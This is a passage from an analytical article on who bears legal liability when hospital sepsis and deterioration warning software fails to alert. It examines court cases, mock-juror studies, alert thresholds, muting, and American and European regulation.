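| Silent | Worried and acted | Whoever the clinician called, or the hospital, failed to respond properly | A poor excuse for a colleague who never examined the patient |
| Silent | Worried but did not act | A competent clinician would have sought help | A weak defence for doing nothing |
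| Silent | Not worried | A competent clinician would have noticed the decline | The best defence of the five, though not a complete one |

Dismissing an alert isn't careless in itself when at least several in every ten alerts are false. But the computer records the dismissal, and a lawyer can show that record to a jury. A clinician who disagrees with an alert is safer writing down what they examined and why they disagreed than closing the pop-up without explanation.

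If a worried nurse phones a doctor about a patient the system has not flagged, the nurse has probably done what the law requires, unless the patient keeps getting worse and the nurse has another way to get help. A doctor who stayed away because the score was low is in a weaker legal position, because the doctor set aside a report from someone at the bedside in favour of a score that was calculated without it.

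Acting on a worry can also do harm. If a nurse or doctor gives a large volume of fluid to a patient who turns out not to have sepsis, the family could cite the lack of an alert as evidence that the clinician overreacted. In the first section's example, a 16% risk justified a bedside review but not a transfer to intensive care, and a court might similarly distinguish between simple steps and risky ones.

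A clinician who was worried, saw no alert and did nothing has the hardest position to defend, because their worry shows that they foresaw the danger. In the same example, the risk without an alert was still three times the level at which a review was worthwhile. The lack of an alert might therefore excuse not transferring the patient, but it would hardly excuse not asking for a review.

A defence lawyer's one good reply is that clinicians' estimates can be far too high. If "30%" meant 5%, as the Minneapolis figures suggested it might, waiting would look much more reasonable. The reply is weaker if the clinician's concern was specific. *Malpractice Claims Involving AI Tools Are Emerging* gives the example of a patient with early sepsis and borderline vital signs whom software marks as fit to go home, although an emergency doctor feels something isn't right. The article advises against overlooking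 that feeling in an experienced clinician.

Ms. Dee's case is the last in the table. Her impression matched the software's output, so the missing alert is some evidence that the decline was hard to see. It doesn't remove her duty to observe Mr. Park. How far she could reasonably rely on VitalSign depends on what the hospital had told her about it.

### Court cases about software

There is little case law on any of this. Mello and Guha (2024), in *Understanding Liability Risk from Healthcare AI*, reviewed 803 court cases and studied 51 decisions about physical injuries involving AI or other software, some of them outside health care. None of the cases they describe concerns a deterioration or sepsis alert that failed to appear. Such a claim may have been decided since, and others may have settled without a judgment.

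The nearest case is *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation* (2023). A heart-screening program gave a "normal" result for a young adult whose relatives had been born with heart defects. The physicians followed that result, and the patient died within weeks. The court let the claim against the physicians go to trial, on the argument that they should have questioned the result or reached the right answer themselves. The computer's false "normal" was not enough to end the case, though the court did not decide whether the physicians were negligent.

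The court dismissed the ordinary negligence claim against the company, partly because it was not a "healthcare provider" under state law and partly because of its licence. Under that licence, the clinic kept final responsibility for interpreting scans, according to HLC's *AI in health care pushes courts to redefine liability frameworks*. If other courts reason the same way, a contract term that nurses may never have read could help decide who is responsible when a warning system misses a deteriorating patient.

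An explicit "normal" is more reassuring than a missing alert, so a clinician who relied only on a missing alert might have even more to explain. But the HeartWise physicians had a single result to consider, while a ward nurse has several patients and, when no alert appears, no result to question.

*Lowe v. Cerner* suggests a better way to sue over something that failed to happen. A badly designed screen led physicians to believe they had scheduled medication when they hadn't, and the court upheld the claim. Mello and Guha found that plaintiffs struggle when they can show only that software made an error, and do better when they can point to a specific flaw. Saying that the model missed a patient shows only an error. An example of a specific flaw is a display that looks identical whether the patient's score is low, the alerts are muted or the blood count is missing, which a patient's lawyer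 could easily explain to a jury.

One Texas case involved a sepsis screen that apparently didn't use software. Legal Newsline's *Widow loses bid to revive lawsuit over husband's sepsis death* (2025) reports that a nurse screened Daniel Arredondo for sepsis in an emergency room in January 2016 and that he later died of it. His widow lost at trial and again on appeal. The appeal was about the jury instructions, so it didn't settle whether a reassuring screen is a defence.

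The shortage of cases is a poor measure of how often missing alerts harm patients because, as Mello notes, few negligent injuries of any kind lead to a claim.

### What mock jurors decided

Researchers have tried to fill the gap by asking the public to judge hypothetical cases. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2020) surveyed a nationally representative sample of 2,000 American adults. According to HealthExec, each participant read one of four scenarios in which an AI recommended either standard or non-standard care and a physician either accepted or rejected the advice.

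When the AI recommended standard care, participants judged physicians less harshly for accepting the advice than for rejecting it. When it recommended non-standard care, participants showed no similar leniency towards physicians who rejected the advice and gave standard care. If jurors regard a missing alert as advice to continue routine care, they might also judge a nurse who did so less harshly. But a treatment recommendation is a statement about the patient, and jurors may not see a missing alert that way. The physicians in the scenarios also weren't ignoring worries of their own.

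A second experiment, published by Michael Bernstein and colleagues in NEJM AI in 2025, comes closer because it includes an AI that misses something. More than 1,300 participants read about a radiologist who was sued after failing to find an abnormality, either a brain bleed or a lung cancer, according to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025). Some read that an AI had flagged the abnormality, others that an AI had missed it too, and others that the radiologist had no AI. Some of those who read about an AI also learned its error rate.

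| Share who sided against the radiologist | AI flagged it | AI also missed it |
|---|---|---|
| Brain bleed | 72.9% | 50.0% |
| Brain bleed, error rate given | 48.8% | about a third |
| Lung cancer | 78.7% | 63.5% |

Most of the percentages come from AZmed, a company that sells AI for radiology, and the one-third figure comes from Medicine@Brown (2025). If the groups were equal in size, each had about 133 people, so each percentage could be off by about eight points.

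Half of the participants blamed the radiologist for missing the brain bleed even when the AI had missed it too, and nearly two-thirds did so for the cancer. An AI's miss is therefore far from a complete defence. Contradicting a correct AI made the radiologist look much worse, and this effect was larger than any protection the radiologist gained when the AI missed the finding too.

Telling participants about the AI's errors reduced blame in both columns, but probably for different reasons. When the AI had flagged the bleed, they learned that half of its flags were false, which makes it more forgivable to ignore one. When the AI had missed the bleed, they learned its false omission rate (100% minus the negative predictive value), which is the share of scans it passes as clear that contain the abnormality. If this rate is low, the AI is nearly always right when it passes a scan as clear, so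 a bleed it missed must have been hard to see.

On a ward, the same kind of number would be misleading. In the first section's table of 1,000 patients, the false omission rate is 2.3%, although the system misses 40% of those who deteriorate. A hospital's lawyer would prefer to give the jury the 2.3% and argue that nobody could have expected trouble. The family's lawyer would prefer to use the 40% to argue against relying on the system at all. Bernstein's result applies only to jurors who hear the false omission rate, and as far as the published accounts show, nobody has tested how jurors respond to the percentage of deteriorating patients missed.

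AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) reports a follow-up study in which participants sided with the patient less often when the radiologist had done an AI-assisted double read than after a single read. This fits the earlier suggestion that nurses should record their own judgement before they open a score. But in the study's scenario the AI had flagged the bleed and the radiologist had missed it, so the study can't show whether a second look protects anyone when the AI misses it too.

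### What doesn't carry over from radiology

When a case involves a scan, an expert can show jurors the bleed in court, and they can judge for themselves how visible it was. Jurors can't see what a patient's colour was at two in the morning. They have to rely on what the nurse charted and remembers, and people who work with automation sometimes remember cues that never appeared.

Radiology AI also assesses a single scan at a single time, whereas a ward system may give no alert for three days, for reasons that change from hour to hour. The radiologist in these scenarios works alone, but a ward patient's care passes between nurses, doctors and a response team, each of whom can reasonably say that somebody else had more information.

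Most importantly, the radiologist in the "both missed" version saw nothing wrong. That matches Ms. Dee but not the nurse who saw something wrong and held back because the screen showed no alert. Neither experiment tested how jurors would judge that nurse. They might be harsher, since the nurse knew more, or more lenient, since the software had led the nurse to abandon a correct opinion.

Participants in online studies also decide alone, without hearing expert witnesses or discussing the case with 11 other jurors. In England, judges decide nearly all clinical negligence claims without a jury, so these percentages are an even weaker guide to outcomes there.

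### The hospital's decisions

Several of the reasons for a missing alert are choices the hospital made months earlier. An employer is usually liable for the negligence of the nurses it employs, so the hospital will often pay whether the claim concerns a nurse's negligence or the hospital's own choices. In the second case, the alleged fault is the hospital's, and the nurse may have done nothing wrong.

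The alert threshold is the clearest example. Learned Hand, an American judge, proposed in 1947 that a party is careless if the burden of a precaution (B) is less than the probability of harm (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L):

careless if B < P × L

In the earlier comparison from Mass General Brigham, about 5% of the extra alerts from a lower threshold were true. Suppose responding prevents a death in one of every ten true cases. P is then about 0.5%, and skipping the extra reviews is careless if a death is more than about 200 times as bad as the burden of one review. If a review takes half an hour, 200 reviews take 100 hours of staff time. Most people would say a life is worth more than that, so under the formula almost every hospital that doesn't lower its threshold seems careless.

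That conclusion is too quick, because B should include the effect of the extra alerts on other patients' care. If they make staff slower to respond to real alerts, or take a doctor away from a sicker patient, the burden is much larger than half an hour per alert, and nobody has measured it well. Courts also tend to judge medical decisions by professional standards rather than arithmetic. A hospital that chose its threshold deliberately and recorded its reasons would probably be safe from liability, but the same threshold would be harder to defend if the hospital had accepted the vendor's default without reviewing it.

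A hospital that sets a high alert threshold needs to tell staff not to rely on the alerts alone. The Wigan hospital knew that its red alerts caught few deteriorations and kept NEWS2 alongside them. If a hospital used the same setting but let nurses believe that the alerts covered everyone, they could mistake the absence of an alert for a sign that a patient was stable.

Muting alerts may expose the hospital to more liability than setting a threshold does. When a patient's score crosses the threshold while alerts are muted, the log shows that the software detected the risk and that a setting kept the warning from staff. The family then doesn't need to prove that a better model would have detected the risk. They still have to show that someone would have responded to the warning and that the response would have helped.

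A hospital also has to check whether the system works on its own patients and keep it up to date. In *Ambrose v. St. Joseph's Hospital of Atlanta*, one of the cases Mello and Guha describe, patients alleged that they were harmed because the hospital had not updated the software on a surgical microscope. They could sue for ordinary negligence because the software managed administrative functions. It is uncertain whether a court would treat sepsis software the same way, since it influences clinical decisions. But outside tests of Epic's first sepsis model have been public since 2021, and a hospital that still relies on it can't easily claim that nobody could have known how often it misses sepsis.

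The older tools are not a very safe alternative. According to AHRQ PSNet, an American government site on patient safety, sepsis alerts in electronic records commonly require two SIRS signs, a rule that misses one in eight severely ill patients with sepsis in intensive care. A maker or hospital facing a claim about choosing the new system therefore has a good answer, because it can fairly argue that patients were no safer before. That argument is weak against a claim about withdrawing the nurses' own screening.

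The hospital is also responsible for staffing. A right to call a second team has little legal or practical value if no team is available to respond. If a nurse calls for help and nobody is free to come, the nurse is not at fault, whatever the screen showed.

The hospital's easiest duty to meet is telling staff how often the system misses deteriorating patients. Without that number, a nurse can't judge how much reassurance to take from the absence of an alert. Disclosure also shifts some of the responsibility to the nurse. A nurse who knew that the system missed 40% of cases and still felt reassured has less of an excuse than one who had never heard the figure. Some staff might therefore suspect that a hospital publishes its miss rate to protect itself, and it may, but patients are still better off if nurses know the rate.

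Hospitals can try to pass some of the cost to the developer. Mello and Guha suggest contracts in which the developer pays for errors in the model's output and the hospital pays for poor deployment or misuse. When an alert is missing, it can be unclear which of these is the cause. At Michigan, Epic's second model caught 60% of sepsis cases at a threshold of 14. If a patient with a score of 13 died, the hospital could argue that the model's score was too low, and the developer could argue that the hospital had set the threshold too high. A contract that doesn't mention missed cases wouldn't settle which of them pays.

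### Why a missing alert leaves little trace

When a system raises a false alarm, it logs the time, the patient and the person who dismissed the alarm, and someone usually complains. When the system misses a deteriorating patient, there is no alert for staff to report. Their incident forms describe a late transfer or an unexpected cardiac arrest, and if the patient dies, the death certificate gives the disease. Staff may not know that software was scoring the patient.

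Of the 1,000 patients in the table, 125 appear in the alert log, 30 with correct alerts and 95 with false ones. The log omits the 20 patients the system missed, so a quality team that reviews only the log may conclude that false alarms are the system's main problem. To find the missed patients, the hospital has to start with everyone who died, had a cardiac arrest or moved to intensive care, and check the system's output in the hours before.

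That search works only if the hospital has kept the scores, the threshold, the mute settings and the version of the model in use at the time. Mello advises hospitals to document inputs, outputs, versions and the reasons for accepting or rejecting recommendations. The last item doesn't apply to a missing alert, since there was no recommendation to reject. The others would show whether the score was low, the data were missing or the alert was muted. Without those records, a family can't identify the specific flaw that courts tend to ask for.

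A nurse's worry may also go unrecorded. The nurses' worry scores at the Mayo Clinic were on paper forms outside the medical record, and many hospitals don't record such scores. If a nurse was worried but didn't call for help, the record may therefore look the same as if the nurse had noticed nothing.

This gives clinicians an incentive to delay recording a concern. Writing "I am worried about this patient" helps a nurse who then calls for help, because it proves they had a reason to call, but it harms a nurse who doesn't call. A nurse who is unsure whether to call may find it safer to write nothing until they have decided, which deprives the next shift, and systems such as CONCERN, of an early sign. Hospitals could reduce the problem by making a recorded concern trigger a review automatically, so that clinicians don't have to decide whether to act on a worry they have written down.

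### The maker and American rules

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, and software that supports clinical decisions counts as a device unless it meets four conditions. The fourth requires that professionals can independently review the basis for a recommendation and don't have to rely primarily on it. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (reissued 29 January 2026) states that software for a critical, time-sensitive decision does not meet this condition, because the clinician is unlikely to have time for that review.

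*Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (Faruq and Deoras, 2026) includes warning systems among its examples of devices. One program detects sepsis from a patient's information and sends an alert, and another analyses hourly oxygen and heart-rate readings for signs of deterioration. The agency is much more lenient when there is time to think. It does not intend to enforce device rules on certain software that predicts a patient's future risk of heart trouble, but a version that predicts an event in the next 24 hours remains under its oversight.

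The FDA's definition of automation bias includes failing to act because no prompt came, and the FDA expects the bias to increase when a decision is urgent. The agency therefore accepts that people will sometimes wait for a prompt, which makes it harder for a maker to argue that waiting for an alert is an unforeseeable misuse of its product.

The guidance is not binding, however, and a type of software can count as a device without the FDA having reviewed a particular hospital's product. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) notes that many decision-support tools inside the electronic record fall outside device review. A hospital has to ask its supplier whether the FDA has reviewed its product.

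FDA review can also make it harder for patients to sue. Mello and Guha explain that under a doctrine called preemption, federal approval of certain devices blocks injury claims in state courts. Where claims aren't blocked, most states require the patient to show that a reasonable, safer design existed. For a prediction model, that could mean showing that a different model would have flagged this patient without missing others, which is nearly impossible without access to the maker's data.

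The FDA guidance suggests that software show clinicians when inputs are missing or corrupted, which a nurse needs to know when the system hasn't raised an alert. But the suggestion is meant for developers who want to satisfy the fourth condition and stay outside the device rules. A sepsis alarm can't satisfy that condition, so the recommendation may never take effect on the ward.

Since January 2025, a separate set of federal rules has required makers of certified health records to give users 31 facts about each predictive tool they supply, including who built it, its known risks and limits, how the maker validated it and how well it performs. The California Attorney General (2026) compared this "model card" to a nutrition label. The rules also required makers to apply risk management to the tools.

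The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which runs the certification programme, published a rule on 28 October 2026 that removes both requirements. The rule takes effect on 28 December, according to GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services*, except for a few provisions that start on 1 January. ONC had proposed removing 34 of the programme's 60 criteria. The final rule removes only 14, but it still drops the model cards.

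ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026) presents the changes as a way to reduce the burden on developers and encourage competition. According to Nonalgorithmic, the office also argued that clinicians rarely opened the cards during care, and that the safety of algorithms is a matter for the FDA and anti-discrimination rules. Clinicians probably did rarely open the cards, which had 31 entries, but this is mostly beside the point because the readers who mattered were the people who choose thresholds and write instructions for staff. Most of the public comments opposed the change, some for this reason.

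After December, a hospital that wants a sepsis model's miss rate, or the results for patients like Mr. Park, will have to require them in its contract. Mello and Guha think hospitals have strong bargaining power because many AI companies are competing for their business. Their argument is less convincing when the warning system comes from the company that supplies the hospital's whole record system, since the hospital can't credibly threaten to leave over one model. Mello also observes that liability tends to fill the gap where there is little regulation. If so, removing the cards may lead to more lawsuits over information that a hospital could have had but didn't ask for.

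### European rules

European law is moving slowly in the other direction. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write it into national law. As of early December 2026, claims still fall under the old rules, which will continue to cover systems already on the market.

Under the directive, software counts as a product. An injured person must prove a defect, damage and a link between the two, but doesn't have to prove the maker was careless. A court can order the maker to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if the maker refuses. It can also presume a defect or a causal link if the claimant shows that it is likely and technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. These provisions address the main obstacles that American plaintiffs face.

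Under product liability law, missing a patient does not by itself make a warning system defective. The test is whether the product gives the safety people are entitled to expect, and a system sold with a stated sensitivity of 60% will miss 40% of cases when it works as described. A claimant would have a stronger case if the maker had overstated the sensitivity or the display had hidden missing data. Makers therefore have a good reason to publish their miss rates, since an accurate figure lowers what users can expect.

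Hospitals that adapt their software risk being treated as its maker. The directive applies that status to anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control. When a hospital retrains a model on its own patients' data, using the vendor's tools and instructions, it isn't clear whether the change is outside the vendor's control, and courts will have to decide. Each country's law still governs negligence claims against doctors and nurses.

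As written, the EU's AI Act will eventually require high-risk systems to log events automatically and their makers to state accuracy in the instructions for use, which would help with the lost trace and the unknown miss rate. According to the law firm Cooley, an amending regulation that changed the dates came into force on 27 July 2026. The European Parliament gives 2 August 2028 as the new date for AI in products already covered by EU safety legislation, which includes medical devices. Stand-alone high-risk systems have until 2 December 2027.

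Even in 2028 the duties may not apply in full. SCL's *Council of the EU approves AI Omnibus reforms* explains that the European Commission can limit the AI Act's application where medical-device law already contains similar requirements. This saves companies from doing the same paperwork twice. Whether it weakens protection depends on how similar the requirements are, and device law was not written with silent prediction models in mind.

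### The argument over blame

Professional bodies have mostly held that the clinician remains accountable. The American Nurses Association's 2015 code of ethics made nurses accountable for their practice even when a system or technology fails. In 2024, the Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the bodies that license American doctors, took a similar view of doctors who use AI.

There are good reasons to hold the clinician responsible. Only the clinician can walk over and look at the patient. A patient who is getting worse also needs one identifiable person who must act, and if everyone could blame the software, perhaps nobody would act. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told Medical Economics (2025) that the safest way to use AI for now is to confirm a judgement, not to replace it. But when a nurse isn't worried and sees no alert, the warning system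 can confirm a mistaken judgement. In Mr. Park's case, both the nurse and the system were wrong.

The opposing argument is best known as the "moral crumple zone", a name the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish gave it in 2019. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argued that the human operator similarly absorbs the blame when an automated system fails, which protects the system's reputation. Her examples included the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the crash of Air France Flight 447, where public blame fell heavily on operators who had limited control over how the automation behaved.

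Much of this applies to a hospital ward. Nurses don't choose the threshold, the mute or the number of staff, and most can't see how the model works. In the HeartWise licence, the maker assigns the final decision to clinicians in advance. In the experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, clinicians missed more treatments when the AI gave no prediction, even after being told explicitly to make their own assessment. If a mistake is that predictable, punishing the people who make it is unlikely to prevent many repeats. The airline research also found that external accountability had no significant effect on how carefully pilots checked their automation.

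Elish's argument fits less well when the clinician was worried. A nurse who sees that a patient looks grey, thinks they are in danger and tells nobody has information that the hospital and the software's maker lack. The missing alert may explain the nurse's decision and might reduce the blame, but the nurse could still have called for help. The exception is a ward where nurses who call are ignored or reprimanded, because the hospital is then partly responsible for the nurse's silence.

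The American Medical Association's policy offers a useful test. It would place liability on whoever is best placed to know a system's risks and prevent the harm. That is usually the hospital when a patient's alert was muted. It is the maker when a patient's score was low and the maker had exaggerated what the model could detect. A nurse who was worried about the patient and could easily have called for help bears a real share of the liability.

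*How Much Can Potential Jurors Tell Us About Liability* (2021) points out that liability is also likely to influence what physicians, hospitals and developers do. If real juries behave like Bernstein's participants, ignoring a correct alert is legally much riskier for a clinician than missing something that the software also missed. A clinician worried about liability who had two patients to see would then go first to the one with the alert, even if the other seemed more worrying. Courts could correct this by giving a recorded concern the same weight as an alert, so that failing to follow up either one would need an explanation.

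By the same test, Ms. Dee bears little of the blame for Mr. Park's death, unless he showed signs that a competent nurse would have caught on an ordinary round. Her hospital had replaced a check on every patient at every shift with a tool that gives no alert when the predicted risk is below 25%. If the hospital did so without finding out how the tool performs on surgical patients with unusual baselines, or without telling her, a claim should start with that failure.
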